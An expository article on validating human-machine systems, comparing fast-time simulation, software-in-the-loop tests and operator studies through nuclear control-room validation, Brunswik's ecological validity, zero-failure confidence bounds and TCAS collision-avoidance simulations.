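# Combining simulation, software-in-the-loop tests and operator studies to validate human-in-the-loop systems

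## What the three kinds of evidence are

A human-in-the-loop system is one whose outcome depends on the actions of both a person and a machine. Examples include airliners, nuclear control rooms, and software that advises a specialist who makes the final decision. The operator is the trained person who runs or supervises the system, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, clinician or reactor operator. Engineers can use three kinds of evidence, or layers, to assess whether the person and machine will work safely together: computer simulation, tests of the real software in a simulated environment, and controlled studies with people.

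Suppose a power plant installs a tool to advise its control-room operators during alarms. When a pump trips, a hundred alarms may come up within two minutes, most of them caused by the same fault. The tool reads the alarms and the plant's measurements, displays the most likely cause and recommends a procedure for it. The operator may follow the recommendation, check it against other instruments or ignore it. An operator who notices wrong advice in time can prevent harm, but may also miss correct advice while busy with something else. A stuck sensor may lead the tool to a wrong diagnosis that the operator then acts on. Testing the tool or the operator alone therefore cannot give the failure rate of the two together.

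Validation determines whether a system can achieve its intended use in its operational environment. This wording follows NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing human factors in control-room designs. Verification checks the design against its specification. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) makes the same distinction, in which validation concerns how a design performs and verification concerns its characteristics. For the alarm-advice tool, verification would establish that an operator can read the text from the chair and that each recommendation appears within the two seconds the specification allows, but a tool that passed every such check could still lead tired operators into the wrong procedure.

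Validation also differs from the tests that designers run for themselves, for instance to choose between two screen layouts. In validation, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes it, a team with some independence from the designers sets acceptance criteria (the thresholds a result must meet to pass) before the tests. This keeps the team from choosing thresholds to fit the results. One criterion for the tool might be that every crew starts the correct procedure within five minutes in every scenario, where a scenario is a defined starting situation and sequence of events.

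### What is real and what is simulated

A pure simulation models every part of the system, including the operator, from data and assumptions. For the alarm-advice tool, a program would generate a fault, compute the plant's response and the resulting alarms, and apply a simplified version of the tool's logic. It would then use an operator model, which is a rule, a probability distribution or a program that stands in for the person. A crude operator model might accept the advice nine times in ten, after a delay of around 40 seconds. Because there is no live person to wait for, the simulation can run faster than real time, which is called fast-time simulation, and engineers can repeat it many thousands of times with different faults and delays. If the models are right, engineers learn which combinations end badly and how often. The simulation can't test whether real operators accept the advice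 nine times in ten, because that rate is one of its assumptions.

A software-in-the-loop test replaces the simplified logic with the tool's actual code. The plant and its sensors remain simulated, and a script can supply the operator's key presses. The test reveals faults in the code and connections, such as two alarms with the same time stamp that the program sorts in the wrong order, or a measurement that froze ten minutes ago but still looks current. A model of the tool would probably contain none of these faults, since nobody knew to include them. The test establishes what advice appears on the screen, when, and under which plant conditions, but not how a person would interpret it.

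A controlled operator study is an experiment in which people perform the task under conditions that the experimenter sets. The people are real, and the displays and the code behind them can be too, but the plant and its dangers are simulated. The nuclear industry's fullest version is integrated system validation. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, describe it as typically a test of professional reactor operators on a full-scope simulator. By the time they wrote, Idaho National Laboratory had run nine simulator studies in which licensed operators tried new digital displays. Testing with people is the only way to see whether operators read the system's advice, believe it or catch its errors. These tests run in real time, so a half-hour scenario takes half an hour.

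### Fidelity and ecological validity

Fidelity is how closely a test environment reproduces the appearance, behaviour and task demands of the real one. A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at another. A full-size copy of a control panel looks right, but if the plant model behind it lets pressure fall too slowly, operators will have more time in the test than they would in the plant. Printed screens on a table look nothing like a control room but may still pose the same diagnostic problem.

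Task demands can matter more than any visible feature of a test. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, describes a depth-perception test from the medical examination of recruits in the Second World War. Recruits lined up rods at equal distance, with almost no depth cue except the difference between the two eyes' images. Their scores showed no appreciable correlation with flyers' performance on tasks that depend on depth perception, such as landing an aeroplane. The test measured the eyesight of real recruits, but its cues had almost nothing in common with those available to a pilot on approach.

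Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, also gave psychology the term "ecological validity", and he meant something narrower by it than most people do now. For him it was a correlation: how well a cue indicates the thing that it stands for, across the situations in which a creature actually finds itself. Stanford Seidner, a doctoral student whose early results Brunswik reports, estimated such correlations from magazine photographs. An object's height in the picture correlated with its real distance at about 0.6, its brightness at only about 0.2. (Seidner had 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue, and Brunswik expected the figures to change.)

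Cue utilisation is how strongly a perceiver relies on a cue, and it is separate from the cue's ecological validity. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates both with an observer who guesses a stranger's age. A visible cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the stranger's true age, and its utilisation is its correlation with the observer's guess.

In Brunswik's scheme, the diagnosis displayed by the alarm-advice tool is a cue to the actual fault. Its ecological validity is how well it tracks real faults across the situations that arise in the plant, and its utilisation is how far operators follow it. Brunswik noted that utilisation can exceed a cue's validity or fall short of it. Here, it exceeds validity when operators follow the advice more readily than its record warrants, and falls short when they dismiss a good tool. A software-in-the-loop test can measure the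 advice's validity against simulated faults, but measuring utilisation requires operators.

Both quantities depend on which situations are sampled, and Brunswik thought his colleagues sampled people with some care but situations hardly at all. In a 1927 study he cites, 274 judges estimated the intelligence of only 12 children, which gave little basis for generalizing to other children, however many judges took part. He suspected that sampling situations might matter more than sampling people, because people are probably more alike than situations are.

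Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means sampling situations as one samples people. In his demonstration, a recorder stopped one university student during her daily routine in 174 situations, had her estimate the size of whatever she was attending to, and measured the object afterwards. In the 93 situations that Brunswik analysed, her estimates correlated with the measured sizes at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. In laboratory figures, a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal one of equal length, and this textbook illusion is quite consistent from person to person. It did not appear in the sampled situations, where the trend ran slightly the other way, though the finding is weak because there were only 25 vertical extents to compare. An effect can hold for nearly everyone in a situation that an experimenter built and still be absent from most of the situations that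 people meet. The method was slow, and Brunswik himself called the working time "almost inordinate".

Control-room practice uses a similar idea. Boring and Lau list sampling of operating conditions among the activities that NUREG-0711 prescribes, so that conclusions about safety can apply to the plant's whole operating life. Representative design has to be adapted for control rooms, though, because a random sample of moments would consist almost entirely of quiet ones. Testers need moments when something goes wrong, so they have to pick rare scenarios deliberately and keep track of how rare each one is.

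*Keep it real*, a paper on experimental control in neuroscience, restates Brunswik's objection that experimenters who manipulate a few hand-picked variables tend to impose relationships among them that do not occur naturally. For example, if a study made the alarm-advice tool wrong in every second scenario to get enough errors to analyse, participants would soon learn a distrust that operators would not acquire in a plant where the tool is wrong once in a hundred times.

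Ecological validity now usually means how far behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the setting the study represents. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* divides it into representative participants, representative conditions, and a task that elicits similar thinking. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, say the meaning drifted because people confused the correlation Brunswik originally called ecological validity with his representative design. They object that the loose term has no agreed definition or measure, so critics can use it to dismiss experiments without saying what standard the experiments failed. They recommend that researchers specify the context that interests them. This is good advice for control rooms, because an engineer can't act on the complaint that a study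 lacks ecological validity without knowing the specific problem, such as that its operators knew a fault was coming, as they would not on a night shift.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the plant's owner wants the operator and tool together to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 alarm episodes, and 60 trials with crews have produced no failures. How strongly do those trials support the claim that the system meets the target?

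If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no disasters in a new operation. They took the rule from a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician Hanley and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

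For 60 trials without a failure, the bound is 4.9%, nearly five hundred times the rate that the owner wants to rule out. One failure among the 60 would raise it to about 7.7%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. No operator study will be that large, because at half an hour each the trials would occupy a simulator eight hours a day for more than five years.

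A fast-time simulation can easily reach 30,000 runs, but even if none of them fail, the result only bounds the failure rate of the model. If the operator model accepts wrong advice less often than people do, more runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. Similarly, a large set of software-in-the-loop runs tightly bounds how often the code gives bad advice in the simulated plant, but doesn't bound how often operators act on it. The kind of evidence with the most trials includes the least of the real system, which is the practical reason for using more than one kind.

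Even the 4.9% bound depends on conditions that operator studies seldom meet in full. The trials must be independent, and ten crews who each work through six scenarios do not supply 60 independent trials, because a crew that misreads the display once is likely to misread it again. The bound also applies only to the population from which the trials came, so Brunswik's point applies here too. Testing sixty crews on one scenario provides some evidence about crews in general but almost none about other scenarios.

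The bound has also drawn statistical criticism because it ignores anything known before the trials began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting such knowledge into a prior distribution, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the data came in, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities obtained by the rule. This hardly matters for a single layer, but it begins to matter when an analyst multiplies a rate from software tests by a rate from an operator study, which is necessary to estimate a rate for the alarm-advice tool as a whole.

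Four views of validation start from these constraints. The first relies on testing the whole system with real operators, the second on simulation that covers rare events, and the third on tests of the real software. The fourth, multi-stage validation, favours a series of coordinated activities that build on one another as the design matures. The views differ on whether a model can replace the operator, whether study participants show the same expertise and follow the same procedures as they would at work, whether a test can reproduce workload and surprise, and whether results from different layers can be combined at all.

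## The case for testing the whole system with real operators

In *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393), a 1997 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues argue that subsystems that each meet their objectives in isolation may still fail together, because performance emerges from the interaction of hardware, software and people. They therefore reject, for control rooms, the older practice of treating a complex system as validated once engineers had shown that its components were reliable. Instead, they explain how to test the complete control room with its operators. They wrote the report's criteria for inclusion in NUREG-0711, the Commission's review guide. The third revision of that guide is O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues' *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012).

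During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators had no direct measurement of the water in the reactor vessel. They inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the cooling circuit. A relief valve on top of this tank stuck open, and the circuit lost water and pressure. Water in the reactor then flashed to steam and pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the gauge showed a high level while the core was short of cooling. The operators concluded that the circuit held too much water and acted on that. One of them later testified that he had interpreted the gauge based on the emergency procedure, which covered the accidents the designers had expected. Several equipment faults contributed to the accident, but this gauge correctly showed a high level, and the operator read it as his procedure had taught him to. Separate checks of the gauge and of the operator's knowledge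 would probably have found nothing wrong.

On this view, validation needs a crew trained for the plant, working with the finished displays and procedures on a simulator that behaves like the reactor. Nobody can stage a serious accident in a working plant, so a realistic simulator is the closest a test can come to one. Software tests and fast-time simulation may help the designers beforehand, but they cannot replace the crew.

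### The steps of the test

The testers should be independent of the designers, who would tend to test the control room against the same assumptions they used to build it. The testers' first large task is to choose the operating conditions. O'Hara and colleagues want a sample of conditions that covers what can happen in the plant, what the crew may have to do, and what makes the work harder.

Plant events range from routine start-up to instrument faults, display failures, and accidents such as a break in a main steam line. The sample should also include some events the designers didn't plan for. Designers plan for single failures, but in practice several often occur together, as O'Hara and Wachtel explain in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*. Testers can find such events in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates which combinations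 of failures could lead to an accident and how likely each one is. The crew's tasks should include every human action that the assessment marks as important, and some problems that no procedure fully covers. Fatigue, poor lighting or a sudden change from a quiet shift to many signals at once can make those tasks harder. Some scenarios should be designed to make mistakes likely, to test whether the crew notices and recovers from them.

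Scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or sure to end well should not dominate the sample. For the alarm-advice tool, a single pump trip that matches one procedure exactly would be a weak test. In a harder scenario, the pump might trip while its backup is out for maintenance, and a level sensor might freeze four minutes later, making the tool's diagnosis wrong. The testers describe each scenario in enough detail to repeat it, including the plant's recent history, the moment or reading that triggers each fault, the phone calls the crew will receive, and the rule for stopping.

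The simulator has to match the real control room in appearance, function, data, timing and surroundings, including ventilation noise. It should include the whole interface, even parts that no scenario uses. A crew may lose time searching through screens for the right display, and a simulator with only the relevant screens would hide that problem. A full set of plant data can also cause display delays that a partial set would not. For important and complex actions outside the control room, the testers may use a mock-up, which should reproduce delays such as the time needed to put on protective clothing. They check the simulator against these requirements before the first trial.

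The crews should be licensed operators who vary in age, skill and experience as the plant's staff do. O'Hara and colleagues exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked because they are good. Participants receive the same training that the plant's staff will receive, but they don't practise the test scenarios. They train until their performance is roughly stable. The testers balance the scenarios across crews and vary their order. If the least experienced crews always got the hardest scenarios, nobody could tell whether a poor result came from the crew or the scenario. Random assignment would solve this only with a large number of crews. Before the real trials, the testers run a pilot study, preferably with different participants.

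Performance measures cover several levels. The top level is whether the plant's temperatures, pressures and safety functions stay within limits. The next is the crew's tasks, including their timing and errors, followed by the operators' workload and situation awareness, which is their understanding of the plant's present state and where it is heading. The last level covers physical matters, such as whether an operator can see a display or reach a control.

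Each measure needs an acceptance criterion, and O'Hara and Wachtel describe four ways to set one. Engineering analysis may supply a requirement, for example that cooling must start within five minutes because damage begins after seven. The testers may instead compare the new control room with an existing one they consider acceptable, or with norms from many earlier evaluations. Where none of these exists, they rely on expert judgement.

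After the trials, the testers compare the results with the criteria and see whether the different measures agree, and someone independent checks the analysis. The owner must correct every design deficiency before the validation ends. If the owner can't fully correct one, they must justify this and address the human performance problem another way. For the alarm-advice tool, the owner would need to redesign a display that crews misread, but might change the procedure if a delay could not be removed.

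### From a few trials to the plant

O'Hara and colleagues concede that "a design can never truly be validated", because no set of tests can show that it will perform acceptably in every circumstance. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory can withstand attempts to refute it but can never be proven. Similarly, when a control room passes a test, the test has failed to invalidate it, and the pass means more if the test was hard.

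To predict the plant's performance from the trials, the testers must then defend four kinds of validity:

- **System representation validity** requires the simulator, crews and scenarios to resemble the real ones where it matters. A test of the alarm-advice tool with engineers in place of operators would fail here.
- **Performance representation validity** requires measures that capture what safety depends on. Asking operators whether they like the tool would not be enough.
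- **Test design validity** requires that the conduct of the test does not produce the result. If a tester warns a crew that the advice may be misleading, the crew's caution says little about how it would behave at work.
- **Statistical conclusion validity** requires that the result would probably hold for other crews and other trials.

The fourth argument depends on where the burden of proof lies. Testers can approve a bad design or reject a good one. O'Hara and colleagues guard against approving a bad one by starting from the hypothesis that performance is unacceptable, so small or badly run tests tend to count against approval. If testers started from the hypothesis that performance is acceptable, a test too weak to detect problems would help a design pass.

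For the same reason, results should lie well inside the acceptable range. Suppose crews have five minutes to start the correct procedure, and six crews take 3:20, 3:35, 3:55, 4:10, 4:25 and 4:35. All six pass. Their mean is 240 seconds and the standard deviation is about 29 seconds. If crews' times follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the next crew is

240 + 2.015 × 29 × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 303 seconds,

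where 2.015 comes from Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The limit is three seconds too long, so six passes out of six would not be enough to reject the hypothesis that the design is unacceptable.

Testers can seldom do this calculation for a whole validation because, as O'Hara and Wachtel point out, they spread their trials over many conditions and repeat each one only a few times. Averages can also mislead, because crews may depart from them for good reasons. For example, an operator may exceed a prescribed rate of change to prevent an automatic shutdown. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend statistical tests where the data allow them, and otherwise a documented judgement that the margin is wide enough. Much of the inference therefore rests on judgement about the scenarios and the margins.

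### The validation of Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 is a pressurised water reactor that Areva and Siemens built on the south-west coast of Finland. In its fully digital control room, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor have eight screens each and share three large displays, with a panel of conventional controls as a backup. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes how the control room was validated. Preparation began in 2015, and two outside consultancies ran the trials in 2019.

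Six licensed crews took part. The four scenarios covered normal operation, abnormal operation and two emergencies, and each was planned to last three to six hours. Three crews worked through each scenario and each crew did two, which made 12 trials. The crews faced unexpected events such as smoke in the control room, a failure of the electronic operating manual and sudden requests from the grid operator. They did not know in advance which scenario they would get, and promised in writing not to pass on details.

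The consultants set success criteria in advance for task performance, human error, situation awareness, communication, coordination and workload. In every scenario, the crew had to avoid causing unforeseen escalation, damage to major equipment or relevant delay. They also had to notice and correct any high-severity error. Each scenario had three to five criteria of its own, such as reaching 25% power in time. It also had four to eight critical points at which observers compared the crew's behaviour with what they expected. Three human factors specialists and three simulator trainers watched the trials.

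The consultants froze the simulation three times in each trial and sent the crew to an adjacent room, where the operators answered questions about their next task, their colleagues' tasks and the most important plant readings. The operators also rated their workload every 20 minutes while the scenario ran.

The questions about situation awareness caused the most trouble. Asked for the next task, one operator might answer "power increase up to 5%" and another "open valve No. 1". Both answers were correct, but observers could not easily tell whether the operators understood the situation the same way. Freezing the simulation slightly earlier or later could also change the right answer. Realism was a problem in one scenario, in which a telephone call was supposed to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room. Some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave at all,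 because they judged the danger differently.

Apart from these problems, Leitner and Miller consider the combination of methods very successful. Before the Finnish regulator, STUK, permitted the first fuel loading, the results helped it conclude that the plant was ready. But Leitner and Miller publish no error counts or pass rates, so outsiders cannot tell how close any crew came to failing. This problem affects the evidence for integrated system validation more widely. *Approaches to performance based evaluations of control rooms in the nuclear domain*, a review of case studies, relied on public documents because companies keep their validation plans and results confidential.

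Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues (2024) published some evidence from later operation in *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room*. They do not name the Finnish unit they studied, but its description fits Olkiluoto 3. In December 2023, 26 of the unit's 30 operators answered a questionnaire. They were generally satisfied with the control room but preferred paper procedures to the electronic ones, which sometimes failed to open or scroll and took up a screen that operators wanted for plant data. Some asked for better alarm prioritisation. The unit's simulator trainers said that human factors issues had emerged after commissioning that the validation tests had not addressed. Koskinen and colleagues note that validation concentrates on incidents and accidents, while these issues concern everyday work. Nothing in the survey suggests that the validation approved an unsafe control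 room, but opinions about normal operation are unlikely to show how crews would cope with a rare accident.

### Objections and replies

Twelve trials are very few. Even if all 12 at Olkiluoto had been independent and free of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 22%, or about 63% for a single scenario with three trials. More trials would help, but each one needs a full simulator and a licensed crew that the plant also has to use for other work.

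Defenders can reply that the test is not meant to estimate a failure rate. The scenarios are deliberately harder than ordinary operation, so the owner learns more from passed scenarios than from the same number of randomly chosen shifts. O'Hara and colleagues also treat the test as one part of a safety evaluation that should use several methods with different weaknesses. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects the test to prove a failure rate of one in 10,000, but it makes the choice of scenarios critical, and the method has no formula for choosing them.

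Twenty-eight specialists met in Charlotte, North Carolina, in February 2015 to discuss what would justify "reasonable confidence" in a control room. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) records their discussions and describes validation as "a test of strength rather than a test of truth". The organisers concluded that confidence and reasonableness were related but separate. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence, while reasonableness also involves cost, schedules, the supply of crews and simulators, and what regulators in different countries expect.

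Participants recommended testing the system with a representative and rigorous set of scenarios, and deciding whether it passes using objective, conservative safety criteria established independently. They also advised owners to validate changes to systems with no safety function, since such changes can alter operators' tasks and worsen their performance. The alarm-advice tool could easily be such a change. These recommendations were individual proposals, which the organisers did not put through a consensus process or peer review. The organisers also found that existing guidance said too little about which specific scenarios would support a general conclusion and how to draw that conclusion from the results. They thought detailed guidance that the interested parties accept as technically sound could largely solve the problem. "Reasonable confidence" would then be partly an agreed standard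 and would not be defined by a single number.

The second objection is that the test comes late. By 2019 Olkiluoto 3 had trained crews, an operating manual and a complete simulator, and a basic flaw in the displays could have meant reworking all of them. Scott Malcolm of the reactor company Candu Energy told the workshop that a final validation must find the design either acceptable or unacceptable, and that contract and project milestones often shape the validation. Such milestones put pressure on everyone to find the design acceptable. Some participants suspected that systems were entering final validation before they were ready.

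O'Hara and colleagues would answer that designers should have settled questions such as alarm coding in earlier development tests, and that the final test has a different purpose. Good preparation makes late surprises less likely but cannot rule them out if, as the argument for the whole-system test holds, some problems appear only when all the parts are together. Supporters of the staged alternative accept this but would let suitable earlier tests count towards the verdict.

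The third objection is that skilled operators can hide a design flaw. If the alarm-advice tool often ranks the wrong cause first, an experienced crew may distrust it, check the pressure trend and still start the correct procedure in four minutes. The plant stays safe and the crew passes, but a tired or less experienced crew might follow the tool into the wrong procedure. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that skilled operators can often compensate for inadequate design, and that measures of plant performance have often failed to detect the strain on the people running it, so they also measure task performance, workload and situation awareness. If a crew succeeds only by working at its limit, its workload ratings should be high even if the plant's temperatures and pressures look normal.

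How well these tests work depends on the measures. At Olkiluoto, the observers recorded errors that operators caught and corrected, since these can reveal a confusing display even when they cause no harm. But situation awareness, one of the measures most likely to reveal compensation, was also the hardest to interpret. The consultants counted a crew as aware if at least one member understood the situation and could act on it. This is a sensible safety criterion, because one alert operator can be enough to keep the plant safe, but a crew would pass even if the other two members had misread a display.

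The plant will rely on its operators' skill too, so compensation is not simply an error in the test. But that skill may change while the fault remains. O'Hara and colleagues warn that a result may no longer apply if the operators change after the test, for instance because the qualification requirements change. To learn how much the tool depends on its operators, an owner therefore needs to find out how often its advice is wrong. A few trials in which good crews correct it will give only a rough idea of this.

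## The case for covering rare events by simulation

Supporters of simulation argue that the most important events are too rare and too dangerous to test with live crews, so they have to be simulated. Aviation engineers have assessed collision avoidance systems this way since the early 1980s. Flight tests help them measure sensors, radio delays and pilots' reactions, but Kuchar explains in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems* that these tests alone can't supply enough data to assess a complete system.

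The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last automatic defence against a mid-air collision. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon and how closely each will pass, and alerts the pilots if both figures are small. To choose a manoeuvre, the software calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then began a standard climb or descent, and it picks the direction that leaves more distance between the aircraft (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). It then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "Climb, climb". If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so a correct advisory won't help if they ignore or misread it.

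### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

The method starts with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. Engineers collect radar tracks, pick out the close encounters, and record the speeds, headings, climb rates, turns and miss distances. Some tracks contain manoeuvres made in response to TCAS. Engineers replace these with the path the aircraft would have followed at its existing rates, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would avoid each other with or without TCAS, and the system would look useless. A program then draws random values from the distributions of these measurements to create new encounters, each about a minute long.

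The computer runs every encounter twice from the same starting point, once without TCAS and once with it. In the second run, the actual TCAS code receives simulated sensor readings, and an operator model responds to the advisories. The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g towards the advised rate of climb or descent. The length of this delay can greatly affect the outcome. In one of Kuchar's examples, two aircraft passed about 700 feet apart without TCAS and 780 feet apart with TCAS and two standard pilots. When one pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of five, TCAS switched between climb and descend advisories on both aircraft, and they passed 50 feet apart. Kuchar picked this encounter to show the problem and thinks it unlikely in real operations.

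The program counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. About one in ten of these would be an actual collision, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a report by the European air navigation safety organisation. The main result is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision | encounter, with the system) / P(near mid-air collision | encounter, without it)

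If 300 encounters in 100,000 end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS and six do with it, the risk ratio is 2%. A ratio above 100% would mean that TCAS caused more near mid-air collisions than it prevented. The six may include some that TCAS failed to prevent and some that it caused, so analysts also report the two kinds separately.

### Why TCAS needed a new version

Version 7.0 of TCAS II, the type of TCAS that airliners carry, had a flaw in its rules for reversing an advisory. If two aircraft at the same height both began to descend at similar rates, the software could reverse its advisories too late or not at all. EUROCONTROL predicted this from analyses and simulations in early 2000.

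On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in Germany when a controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS issued an advisory to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. EUROCONTROL concluded that a reversal of the advisories might have prompted action to avoid the collision. Simulation had exposed the flaw in the TCAS reversal rules more than two years earlier, which is good evidence for the method, although airlines were still flying with those rules.

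Monitoring of real flights revealed the version's other problem, which simulation had not. The advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always required pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but some crews did the opposite. In 2003, an Airbus A320 over France was climbing at about 3,300 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another A320. TCAS advised the crew to slow the climb to 1,000 feet per minute, but they increased it to more than 6,000. The aircraft overshot its cleared level by 1,200 feet and passed the other one with a separation of 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally. When EUROCONTROL simulated the same encounter with a correct response, the climbing aircraft levelled off properly and the other crew received no advisory.

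The spoken words did not tell pilots which way to adjust. This wording was meant to fix an earlier misunderstanding, in which pilots heard "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and sometimes took it as an order to climb. Some pilots also judged the direction by whether a green band on the display lay above or below zero, which works for "Climb" but can mislead them when the advisory is to climb more slowly. In comments published by EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, Boeing blamed the displays alone, saying it knew of no similar problem on aircraft that also show the guidance on the primary flight display.

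Estimates of how often crews went the wrong way differ by a factor of more than ten. Several European airlines found that crews did so in close to 5% of initial advisories of this kind, while EUROCONTROL's radar data from 2009 gave 0.3% to 0.4%. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, said monitoring found up to 23 incorrect responses a year. Version 7.1 changed the reversal rules and replaced the advisories to reduce vertical speed with a single instruction, "Level off, level off".

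### The test on 500,000 encounters

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested the new version at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their encounter model drew on nine months of US radar data, covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They sampled 500,000 encounters from the model and ran each with several combinations of equipment and pilot response. A simulated pilot either gave the standard response or ignored the advisory.

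The table gives the risk ratios before and after the change, along with earlier results from two older encounter models. The earlier results cover only the new reversal rules, not "Level off, level off".

| Situation | 2008 US model | European model | Older US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow TCAS | 1.61% → 1.59% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 2.3% → 2.3% |
| One pilot ignores TCAS | 9.85% → 9.61% | 23.1% → 20.2% | 9.0% → 7.7% |
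| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% → 12.29% | 23.1% → 22.1% | 9.3% → 9.8% |

The improvements in the 2008 model are small but credible, because both versions faced the same encounters and an unlucky sample would have affected both. Espindle and colleagues also counted the encounters in which the two versions led to different outcomes. When one pilot ignored the advisory, the upgrade would prevent 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours and cause 6.3 new ones. They then varied the share of advisories that pilots follow, from none to all, and version 7.1 was safer at every value. Engineers could therefore choose between the versions without knowing the real share. A companion evaluation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, with more than eight million encounters derived from recorded US tracks, also favoured the upgrade.

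The absolute figures are much less certain than the comparison. When one pilot ignores TCAS, the European model gives more than twice the risk ratio of the 2008 US model. Espindle and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fact that TCAS predicts an aircraft's height less accurately when it is climbing or descending. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the US encounters were in level flight, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. In encounters with aircraft without TCAS, the older US model even shows a slightly higher risk after the change.

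Pilots' responses also affect risk more than the software version does. In the 2008 model, one pilot who ignores TCAS raises the risk ratio about sixfold, while the upgrade lowers it by about 2%. Kuchar describes a EUROCONTROL study in which the risk ratio with standard pilots was around 3% to 4%. It rose to 27.2% once the analysts included the expected mix of pilot responses, equipment failures, aircraft without TCAS and pilots' chances of seeing each other. Whether operator models can represent pilots well enough is therefore a major question.

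None of the simulated pilots in the 500,000 encounters responded in the wrong direction. The test could therefore show that levelling off is safe when pilots do it, but not that the new wording would prevent wrong-way responses, which was the reason for the change. EUROCONTROL estimated the collision risk from these responses using records of real flights. In 2004 and 2005 it identified 15 wrong-way responses that led to a missed altitude in French airspace, in 3.93 million flight hours, or 3.8 per million hours. From the miss distances, it estimated that about 1.4 in 1,000 such events would end in a collision. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.4 collisions per billion flight hours, about five times the tolerable rate for a catastrophic equipment fault.

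### Importance sampling

Even in a simulation, plain sampling wastes most of its runs on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. If the true failure probability is p, the relative standard error after n independent runs is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. The other runs serve mainly to establish how rare those failures are.

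Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each result then receives a weight to correct for this. If f(x) is the probability density of scenario x in the encounter model and g(x) is its density in the proposal, the weight and the estimated failure probability are

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ),

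where I(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the proposal raises the chance of failure to 10%, and every failure carries a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is still 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1 in 100,000, but a relative error of 10% now takes only about 900 runs, of which about 90 fail.

In practice, the weights vary. If the proposal rarely produces a scenario that is fairly common in the encounter model, that scenario has a large weight, and a single failure there can change the estimate substantially. If the proposal never produces it, the estimate leaves out any failures there, and the omission can't be detected from the results.

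Espindle and colleagues chose their proposal distribution after a trial of a million encounters, sampled directly from the encounter model, between an aircraft with TCAS version 7.0 and one without TCAS. Most of the near mid-air collisions came from encounters in which the aircraft were going to pass very close together. In the main test, they therefore drew 95% of the planned horizontal miss distances from below 500 feet and 47.5% of the planned vertical miss distances from below 100 feet. About 45% of the encounters met both conditions, whereas only about 0.3% of encounters in the model end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS.

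In the proposal, only about 500 encounters, or one in 1,000, had a planned vertical miss of more than 900 feet. This makes sense if the new software fails in the same kinds of encounter as the old, but a new fault that sent well-separated aircraft towards each other would have had few chances to appear.

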